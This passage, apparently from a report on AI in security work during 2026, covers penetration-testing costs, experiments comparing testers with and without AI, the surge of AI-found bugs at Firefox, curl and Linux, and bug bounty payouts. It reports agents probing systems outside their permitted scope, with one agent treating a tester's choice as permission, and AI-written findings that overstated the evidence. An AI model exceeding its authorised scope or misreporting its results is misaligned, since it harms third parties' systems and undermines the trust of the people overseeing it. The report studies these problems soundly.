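In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS came second and compare a cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional. The second-place result and the $18 cost come from different configurations. The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour in model fees and came seventh. The version that came second, ahead of most of the professionals, cost $59 an hour at the end of 2025. That is $122,720 for a year of 40-hour weeks, close to the $125,034 that the average American penetration tester earns.

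The agents look somewhat better on cost per valid finding. If ARTEMIS's costs accrued at an even rate, ten hours of the mixed version cost about $590 and produced nine valid findings, at $66 each. The GPT-5 version produced six for about $182, or $30 each. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings, and ten hours of a tester's time at the average salary costs about $600, or $87 per finding.

None of these figures includes the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. If an employer paid one person a tester's wage to watch one agent, the $18-an-hour agent would cost about $78 an hour. Any saving depends on how many agents one person can safely watch.

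The study mainly compares the cost of hands-on searching, but a client buys more than that. Before a commercial test, the testing firm agrees with the client which systems are in scope and which must not go down. Afterwards, it writes a report that managers can use and explains which problems to fix first. The firm may also be liable if it damages a system or touches one that belongs to another company. An agent's hourly fee covers none of this, although the ten professionals did little of it either. Salary is also an incomplete measure of what human testers cost, because it excludes benefits, equipment and the hours a consultancy cannot bill.

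Model fees have since fallen relative to what the models can do. In AISI's December 2026 test on the simulated Zero Energy network, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about $11 an hour. The model only had to reach one target, while a penetration tester's job is to document as many important weaknesses as possible.

### Pricing an agent by the task

DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge measured agents' work in units that a buyer might recognise, counting flaws found and flaws repaired separately. The competing systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Only automated systems competed, so the contest doesn't show how they compare with human testers. The average cost of $152 per task excludes the time a maintainer would need to review each patch.

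BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark, expresses agents' results in dollars, using the bounties companies paid. When Lin and colleagues wrote their paper, leading models scored around 50% or less on BountyBench's detection tasks and on several other security benchmarks. Bounties show which flaws companies considered valuable, but they can't predict an agent's income, because if a hundred customers run the same model on the same target, normally only the first to report a flaw collects the bounty.

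AISI estimates how long each security task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, that length was 16 minutes. The figure probably understates what the model could do, because AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task so that results stay comparable over time.

An agent that can manage only short tasks can still collect a respectable list of findings in a penetration test. The test consists largely of many separate attempts, and a failed attempt matters little if the next one succeeds. This may explain how an agent from the same period as the sixteen-minute result came second in a ten-hour test. Agents limited to short tasks should do worse when one success has to build on another.

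### Testers with and without AI

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment from November 2026 that bears more directly on labour. The researchers recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose which person in each pair could use AI. Each participant spent eight hours on an identical copy of a simulated company network, with an outer zone facing the internet and three internal zones behind it. The AI was Claude Code, a general coding agent, running a DeepSeek model. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a human.

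| Measure | 20 testers with AI | 20 testers without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Severity score, average | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Made a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

Testers with AI produced 2.7 times as many valid findings as testers without it, and they found more than twice as many high-severity and critical flaws. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. Each participant received a fee of 1,000 yuan (about $150), and the additional computing cost about 5% of that.

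Working alone, the agent outscored the average tester with AI, but it never got past the outer zone, while 13 of the 20 testers using the same agent did. A client who only counted findings could miss this difference, even though clients pay for a penetration test partly to learn whether an intruder could get inside. A single run is weak evidence of what the agent can do, but the contrast fits the ARTEMIS result, where the agent also tended to submit what it had and move on.

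The testers contributed mostly by directing the agent. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, about one every eight and a half minutes for each tester. In almost half, the tester told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth, the tester restricted or stopped it. In one session the agent concluded that it had run out of options, but the tester told it to keep looking and it eventually got inside. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. The agent working alone spent its time on an application that yielded many findings but no further access. A tester who started with the same application switched the agent to another target and reached the internal network.

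AI also made the testers more alike. Of the 13 who got inside with its help, 12 used the same entry point. Two testers without AI got in by a route that nobody in the AI group managed to use. The testers without AI also found 16 flaws that the AI group missed, including ten of high severity and one critical. The highest individual score in the study went to a tester without AI. If clients' regular testers all rely on the same model, a second opinion may be less useful than it used to be, which could raise the value of a tester who works differently.

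Testers with AI gave the reviewers more to check, submitting 411 candidate findings compared with 139 from the other testers. The reviewers rejected 105 of the AI group's candidates (about a quarter) and 27 of the other group's (about a fifth), so the extra rejections came mostly from the larger volume. Some AI-written reports claimed more than the evidence supported or named the wrong machine. Reviewers also often had to piece together the evidence for one finding from several files. In the terms of the cost model by Pesoli and colleagues, AI made generation cheaper and more productive but increased the total cost of validation.

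The other new problem was staying within scope. The AI group made 505 attempts to test off-limits systems, compared with eight in the other group. Four people accounted for 87% of the attempts, but most of the others made at least one, even though all of them had told the agent which systems it could test. In one session, the agent proposed an off-limits network among several options, the tester selected it, and the agent treated that choice as permission. ARTEMIS stayed within scope throughout, but somebody was watching it constantly. Yu and colleagues recommend technical barriers that block forbidden connections, since a person supervising a fast agent cannot check every action.

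This experiment provides the best experimental evidence on productivity, although it tested only one network and one AI setup. It doesn't show how many testers firms will employ. The researchers fixed the time at eight hours and measured what people found, but a consultancy could use the same gain to sell a more thorough test, which would preserve paid hours, or to finish in fewer days, which would reduce them.

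### Novices and experts

Yu and colleagues did not report results by level of experience. The most careful comparison of experience levels comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two small programs to analyse. Each participant had an AI assistant for one of the programs, chosen at random. Experts averaged six years of experience and novices two.

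The researchers measured the rate of understanding by grading each written explanation and dividing the grade by the time taken. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute. It was then statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate, though with groups this small a modest gap could still exist. The experts' rate did not change significantly. They already recognised much of what the assistant could explain, and false suggestions about vulnerabilities sometimes set them back.

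A larger contest produced the opposite pattern. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, across 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways. The tools also differed between the two studies. The assistant in the reverse-engineering study explained one piece of code at a time, which is what a novice often needs, while an agent that carries out a whole plan needs a user who can tell when the plan is bad.

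Skill with AI is also separate from skill in security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest. Among those who knew little about security but had used AI on many security problems, 64% earned middling or high scores. Among those who had neither security knowledge nor that experience with AI, 85% solved at most one challenge. The top scorers generally had both. Participants rated their own knowledge and experience, and the groups were small.

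The same study recorded how people used the assistant during the contest. Beforehand, most said they would want to understand a command before running it. In practice, the median time between the AI suggesting a command and the participant reporting its result was 23 seconds, and people almost never rejected a command. Some weaker participants pasted in the whole challenge again, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues concluded that giving the AI poor instructions held many teams back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. An autonomous agent, which wrote its own instructions, would have finished second in the contest for about $95 in model fees.

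AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to study potential attackers, and RAND's randomised trial found only weak signs that AI helps novices more than people with technical backgrounds. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models from 2025. On the easiest of three complete simulated attacks, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimated gains were too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, which slowed them down.

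That result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security expertise, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

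Reverse engineering changed just as fast. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the two programs from the study of novices and experts to work on alone. On a seven-point scale, three of the models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, scored within one point of the ten best human performers on each program. These three took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The other six models did worse. Both programs have fewer than 500 lines of code. Doria and colleagues found that the strong models read widely through a program and rarely returned to earlier parts, an approach that becomes harder to sustain as programs grow.

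These later tests change what it means for AI to help novices. If an agent can finish the task alone, a novice who runs it will appear to match an expert, even while understanding little of what happened. An employer could use that novice to produce findings on well-defined problems. The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that this would work less well on an open-ended network, where people had to choose targets, notice overstated results and keep the agent within bounds. A novice might not have noticed, as one tester did from experience, that an attempt was taking too long. That tester told the agent to investigate, and it found the fault, changed its approach and gained full control of an internal machine.

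## What happened to software projects that received many AI findings

The controlled tests ended once someone confirmed a flaw, but software maintainers do most of their work after that point. Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel all received far more genuine findings in 2026 than before, and they had very different numbers of people to handle them.

### Firefox: 423 security fixes in one month

In early 2026, Mozilla, which employs full-time engineers to build and secure Firefox, accepted 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in two weeks of searching. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, as Pesoli and colleagues note. It then built its own AI search system and got early access to Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to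 Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla used AI to find and fix bugs in Firefox. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 failed because the models only read the code and produced too many false positives. In the new system, engineers chose a file, and an agent on a temporary virtual machine looked for a bug in it and tried to write a test case that triggered the bug. The system discarded suspected bugs that it could not reproduce. Mozilla then removed duplicates of known issues, and its staff triaged the rest, wrote, reviewed and tested patches, and scheduled them for release. Much of this pipeline is specific to Firefox, and building it and tuning it with the engineers who received the bugs was harder than switching to a better model.

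Mozilla limited the work of triage by not requiring its engineers to prove that a bug could be exploited. It rates a bug high severity if ordinary browsing could trigger it and the crash shows a recognised kind of memory error. Of the 271 flaws, 180 were rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Most of the 180 would not be enough on their own for an attacker to take over a computer, because Firefox confines web pages to a restricted process and an attacker usually needs several flaws to escape it. Mozilla probably fixes some bugs that nobody could have exploited.

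AI found about four fifths of the 423 bugs. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff found 111, roughly two thirds of them with the same AI pipeline. Outsiders reported the other 41, which is nearly twice the number Mozilla fixed from all sources in an average month of 2025.

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, while others built the pipeline, sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an earlier Mozilla announcement that describes the team as working "around the clock" since February. Mozilla has not said how many hours the work took, so the labour behind each fix is unknown. But few volunteer projects could find 100 developers at short notice.

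The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, expects the surge to end because the browser's defects are "finite". Mozilla still had old bugs to find when it described the pipeline, but it planned to have AI check each new change as developers submit it. Earlier design work was already reducing the number of repairs. Outside researchers had used one technique several times to escape the restricted process, so Mozilla redesigned the browser to block it. Mozilla later saw in its logs that AI agents had tried the technique many times and failed.

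### curl: fewer false reports and more work

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, by the estimate that Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, gives. Daniel Stenberg leads the project and works on it full time with a small core team. No company or foundation owns it, though some of the maintainers sell support to businesses.

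The curl project used to pay for vulnerability reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that curl received so many worthless reports during 2025 and early 2026 that it closed its bounty completely on 1 February 2026. The worthless reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, adds that the number of reports doubled again after curl returned to the HackerOne platform in March, and that the share the maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%. Better models arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much ending payments improved quality, but people kept searching curl for vulnerabilities without pay.

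By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI, quotes Stenberg saying he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

In October curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The previous release had fixed nine. Earlier, the maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports throughout July and used the time to review proposed features, return to neglected parts of the code and take holidays. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Paying support customers kept their service that month, but no other company signed up for it, evidently because the other businesses that depend on curl did not think it was worth paying to avoid a month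 without security triage.

In November, 45 vulnerability reports arrived in a single email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that curl had asked to join. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Forty-one of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. The number of vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and partly because AI models often find odd combinations of options that misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. Recognising such a case requires knowing how people use curl, and that knowledge is mostly in the maintainers' heads.

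The team can't simply ignore minor reports. If curl declines to catalogue a genuine vulnerability, another organisation can do so through the international CVE system, which assigns each public flaw an identifier. The same Anthropic service also found the worst flaw in the October release, a memory error that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and cut two weeks from the release schedule to get the fix out.

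Since 26 October the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fall into those categories. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before users get a fix, and explains that the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas in April Stenberg had thought the year's total might be close to 50.

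### The Linux kernel: the same bugs from several finders

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has thousands of contributors, many of whom work for large companies, but a much smaller team receives its security reports. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that reports to the team had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see duplicates every day, as different people using similar tools found the same bug.

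In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable. The project now treats bugs found with AI as public from the start and wants reporters to send them straight to the relevant maintainer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about a flaw, and Torvalds argued that if one person's AI found it, somebody else's probably has too. Both curl and the kernel reduced their private handling of reports to save labour.

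Like curl, the kernel project found that most of its "security" reports described ordinary bugs. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), this happens because reporters don't know the project's threat model, which defines the attackers and situations it tries to protect against. Torvalds asked people who want to add value to write a patch as well.

A commenter on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, suggests that the kernel's surge in reports may also be temporary, because people are probably reporting bugs faster than developers write new ones. To keep new flaws out, one senior maintainer has tried to require AI review of changes to memory management.

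### Project Glasswing and Patch the Planet

The AI companies that produce many of these findings have published totals across hundreds of projects. Anthropic passes candidate flaws from its open-source scans to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write a report for the maintainer. It sends other findings to maintainers without that check, sometimes at their request. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) that copied the company's public dashboard. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

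| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 (Mythos Preview only) | 37,966 (all Claude models) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month and its total of patched flaws by about 100. Because reports outpaced patches, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory, and some reports will never need a fix. Nearly two thirds of the reports went out without an independent check, and in November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding many duplicates among the reported findings,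 according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

Findings also wait for review before maintainers hear about them. The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the whole process. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into the programme. The share was about 13% by November.

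The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. As of May, the firms had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical. As curl's maintainers also saw, the models are usually right that something is wrong with the code but much less reliable about how serious it is.

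In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not let anyone check. Anthropic's dashboard now lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding the company has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later verify that a published flaw matches the original entry. They still can't verify the total number of candidates.

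Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May: most reports were only a few weeks old, its count missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, the first reason applied to far fewer of the reports. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Customers of a commercial Anthropic scanning product had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they did not have to coordinate with volunteers. The figure does not measure how serious those flaws were, but it fits Mosk's finding that large software firms kept up with their repairs.

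OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's programme of the same name, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write and test the patches. Each project gets an engineer for a week. In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes). Maintainers had already accepted 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

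The latest tally, in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, covers 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 issues (23%), and patches for another 207 were waiting for a decision. The other 1,376, two thirds of the total, had no patch yet, even with specialists assigned to the job. The 23% success rate is nearly twice Anthropic's 12%, plausibly because someone supplies the patches. The comparison is loose, though, because projects apply to join the programme and its issues may include ordinary bugs. At curl, the engineer's week produced 22 issues, and a week later the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

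### Can AI write the repairs too?

These backlogs would matter less if AI could also write the patches, and it can already draft many of them. Maintainers have accepted 70% of the 679 patches written under Patch the Planet. The rest are still open, so the tally contains no rejected patches, either because maintainers have rejected none or because the programme does not count rejections. Specialists also checked the work first, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence of how maintainers would treat patches straight from a model.

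Acceptance is also weak evidence that a patch is correct. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied AI-written changes meant to tidy up code without changing what it does. Developers accepted 73.5% of them. Many of the accepted changes introduced problems that an automated checker could detect, often while removing others, and some introduced possible security problems that nobody visibly discussed.

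A patch can also pass the project's tests and still be unsafe. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 repair attempts by seven agent systems and found such patches. Some left out a necessary protection, some added an incomplete one, and others created a new vulnerability. The AI reviewers built into some of the systems did not catch the confirmed unsafe patches. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models should fail less often. Tests can still miss unsafe patches, though, because most check that software does what its users want, and few check what an attacker could make it do.

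A patch can also stop an attack by breaking a feature. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied repairs to applications that contain a language model. In its analysis of failed repairs, an average of 72.3% of patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. A reviewer who ran only one set of tests could easily have approved such a patch.

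curl's experience suggests that newer models still need a person to finish the job. Some of the patches that came with the 45 OSS-Scanner reports were almost exactly right. More often, the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. The one completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. If curl had merged AI patches automatically, that change would have made its users less safe.

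Nobody has published good figures on how long reviewers spend on each AI-written patch. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that is elapsed time, and much of it may pass with nobody working on the flaw. Repairs can be far quicker when the report is good and the maintainers are available. Trail of Bits reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours.

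The most encouraging case at curl involves AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. Over about a year, its engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities and wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg has only praise for this arrangement, in which a finder with AI tools and skilled staff also does part of the repair work. Trail of Bits has since released tools that let engineers use agents to write patches and check what else a patch changed. Review time per patch will probably fall as such tools improve, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept the change.

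### Who pays the maintainers

Much of the help for maintainers has come as AI credits. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of patching. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic had earlier given $4 million in direct donations. OpenAI gives participating maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro and some API credits, in addition to the engineer's week. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from technology companies for open-source security, including $2.5 million from Amazon's cloud business.

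These sums may be large enough. If each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has reported took eight hours to repair at $100 an hour, the repairs would cost about $4.1 million and take an average of 60 hours for each of the 680 projects. The eight hours is a guess, but the companies involved could afford the total even if it were several times higher. Finding people to do the work is harder, because they must know each project well enough to change it safely. Credits can pay for searching and drafting, but they don't give volunteers with day jobs more time to work on a project.

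Some projects no longer have an active maintainer to pay. The Linux Foundation and its partners have started Akrites, a shared effort that will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages in this position. The people doing this work would have to learn each abandoned codebase before they could repair it.

### Which tasks grew and which shrank

The effort needed to find each flaw fell the most. During the first week of Patch the Planet, a model set up a complete fuzzing system for a widely used library in under a day, a job that Trail of Bits estimates would take one of its experts two to three weeks. Stenberg says that writing a test case that reproduces a flaw was once a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. Most of curl's triage work in 2025 was disproving invented reports, and that work has almost disappeared.

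Projects had more work to do judging severity and writing, reviewing and releasing patches. Each confirmed vulnerability also needs a public advisory, so somebody must work out when the flaw entered the code and which versions have it. At curl, publishing an advisory now creates further work, because researchers immediately use AI to search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. Sorting out duplicate reports also took more work, but that increase may be temporary, since Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools handle duplicates well.

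Trail of Bits also found that models rate nearly everything as critical unless told otherwise, and that the best remedy was for a project to document its threat model and severity rules. AI can then apply some of the maintainers' judgement, which could eventually reduce the increased triage work, but only people who already understand the project can write the first version of the document.

Most of the new work falls to maintainers and in-house engineers, but specialist firms are getting some of it. The six firms that check Anthropic's findings and the Trail of Bits engineers are paid for work that maintainers would otherwise do unpaid. A consultancy that loses income from finding vulnerabilities could instead charge for confirming and fixing them, if someone funds the work. So far, AI companies are paying for much of it.

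Firefox, curl and the kernel are unusual because they are old, written largely in languages prone to memory errors, and famous enough to attract many people looking for vulnerabilities and some outside help. An obscure package may receive fewer reports but have nobody to read them. By November, maintainers had not responded to about 1,450 (29%) of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, though some of those reports were recent. Companies' own software may follow a pattern closer to Firefox's, because managers can move paid staff onto repairs, but most companies do not publish the figures that would confirm this.

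The cases also cover only the first months of intensive searching, and the surge may not last. OSS-Scanner's November results were nearly all trivial, which could mean that curl is running out of serious vulnerabilities, although the same service had found one of curl's worst in September. New models can also find vulnerabilities in code that earlier models have searched. Patch the Planet engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that, according to a maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits, had already been through a professional audit and countless AI scans.

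## What bug bounty programmes now pay for

Bug bounties are among the few public prices in security work. Consultancies usually negotiate their fees in private, but companies with bounty programmes publish what they will pay for each kind of flaw. The largest also announce how much they paid in a year and to how many people. Google and Microsoft have recently paid record totals, while several open-source projects have stopped paying. Google has cut its usual rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser but offers up to $1.5 million for the hardest attack on its phones.

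### Reports arrived faster than platforms could check them

In March 2026 Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Submissions may have risen much less, because a queue can grow by a much larger percentage than arrivals do. If a platform checks 100 reports a day and has 200 waiting, an increase in arrivals from 100 to 135 a day more than quadruples the queue in three weeks. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* nevertheless describes Bugcrowd's figure as submissions more than quadrupling.

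Bugcrowd investigated who was sending the reports. Some accounts appeared to belong to security firms that were training AI systems. These firms sent thin reports from several accounts at once and, without asking, used Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach their models which findings count as valid. Other accounts belonged to newcomers who ran AI agents and did not check the output. A smaller but growing share of the reports came from automated pipelines that sent near-identical copies in bulk.

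Bugcrowd did not say how many reports were valid, invalid or duplicates, and few programmes publish those figures. Google has said only that the "vast majority" of automated submissions to its open-source programme are invalid. In 2023 and 2024, most reports to Google already led to no bug for a product team to fix, according to Wang and colleagues, who had access to its internal records. AI has since increased the number of such reports and made them look more convincing.

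A bug bounty programme can cope with heavy AI use. Wordfence, which pays for reports of flaws in software for WordPress websites, received 1,718 submissions in March 2026 (Wordfence, 2026). Researchers said they had used AI in 16% of reports in late November 2025 and in about 66% by spring, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). They have little reason to misreport this, because Wordfence pays the same with or without AI. Wordfence presented the payments as worthwhile.

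### Record totals and what each hunter received

The two largest sets of published accounts, Google's and Microsoft's, have similar totals but different averages per person paid. The Google totals below come from heise online's *Google*. The Microsoft totals come from Microsoft (2025) and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026).

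| Programme and period | Total paid | People paid | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 | $17,900 |
| Google, 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | $22,900 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $17 million | 344 | $49,400 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $20 million | 562 | $35,600 |

Google's average rose by 28%, while Microsoft's fell by 28%. This may be partly because Google's figures stop in December 2025, before the strongest models appeared, whereas Microsoft's run to June 2026. Microsoft also saw a notable rise in submissions in the second half of its year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

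Microsoft's hunters submitted an average of 4.5 eligible reports each in the later year, for a total of 2,531. The year before, they averaged 4.3 each, for a total of 1,469, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record 17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*. The whole decline in earnings per person came from the drop in the average payment per eligible report, from about $11,600 to $7,900.

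The average payout fell partly because Microsoft widened the range of targets. It began to reward flaws in third-party and open-source components that its services use, and paid more than $800,000 for over 300 extra reports, or about $2,700 each. Without them, the average would still have dropped to roughly $8,600, so the wider scope explains only about a fifth of the fall. The rest could be because hunters reported less serious flaws or because Microsoft paid less for flaws of the same severity. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations, although eSecurity Planet suggests that AI brought in many simpler reports.

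These averages don't show what a typical bug hunter earns. They leave out everyone who searched and earned nothing, and many hunters work on several companies' programmes. The money is also unevenly spread. The top researcher on Google's leaderboard earned $811,000, according to VPNCentral's *Google paid a record $17.1 million for bug reports in 2025*. If all of that came in 2025, one person received nearly 5% of Google's payouts for the year.

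The average report submitted to Google's cloud programme in 2025 earned about $2,000, including those that earned nothing. The programme processed 1,774 reports and paid 143 people about $3.6 million, an average of about $25,000 each.

Most participants do not make a living from bounties. Wang and colleagues studied a Google programme in which 487 people found 957 flaws over two years, about two each, and the vast majority of newcomers never found one. They distinguish professionals, who treat bounties as a major source of income, from incidental finders, who report flaws they found while using a product or as a hobby. Lower rewards would hurt professionals much more, because incidental finders need only enough money to make writing the report worth their time.

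Companies also pay a sizeable part of the money to researchers they have invited or selected. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four invitation-only hacking events that together produced more than 380 reports and cost about $2.9 million, or 17% of Google's bounty payments that year. The most expensive event, on cloud software, paid an average of $12,300 per report. Microsoft's annual contest, Zero Day Quest, has an open qualifying round and a live event for selected researchers, and accounted for $2.3 million of the company's $20 million in bounties. A newcomer with an AI agent can send reports to the public programmes but cannot join the live events without a record of good findings.

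### Programmes that stopped paying

Open-source projects rarely have money for bounties, so many relied on the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne runs and that companies and other donors have supported since 2013. HackerOne stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026 but continued to process existing ones (HackerOne, 2026).

HackerOne's stated reason for this pause was that AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Worthless reports probably don't explain it, because the Internet Bug Bounty paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and announced. An invented flaw could waste a maintainer's time but could hardly earn a reward. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, so on a $1,000 reward, the volunteers who checked the report, wrote the patch and released it shared $200. That split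 made sense when finding the flaw was the hard part. Once findings became plentiful, the fund was spending most of its money on them even though projects already had too many.

The Node.js project, which maintains software that runs JavaScript on servers, lost its bounty programme as a result. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* stresses that the decision was not the project's own and that it has no independent budget for rewards. The project still accepts reports and would consider paying for them again if it found a sponsor. Computing reports that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its payments in April 2026 and hoped to resume them.

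These projects may not lose many findings. Stenberg saw curl receive more and better reports after it ended its bounty. People search well-known open-source code for credit, to promote a product or to test a new model, so at least for now, bounties for ordinary flaws in such code can fall to zero without reducing the number of reports. Less famous projects don't offer those rewards, so curl is a poor guide to what will happen to them.

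Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays for flaws in code that Google publishes for anyone to use, partly closed for a different reason. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting one category of report, citing the rise in invalid automated submissions. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

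Google paused only part of the programme, although some headlines said it had suspended all of it. The reward categories below are Google's, and the amounts come from a price list it published before the pause.

| Type of flaw | Most important projects | Standard projects | After 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
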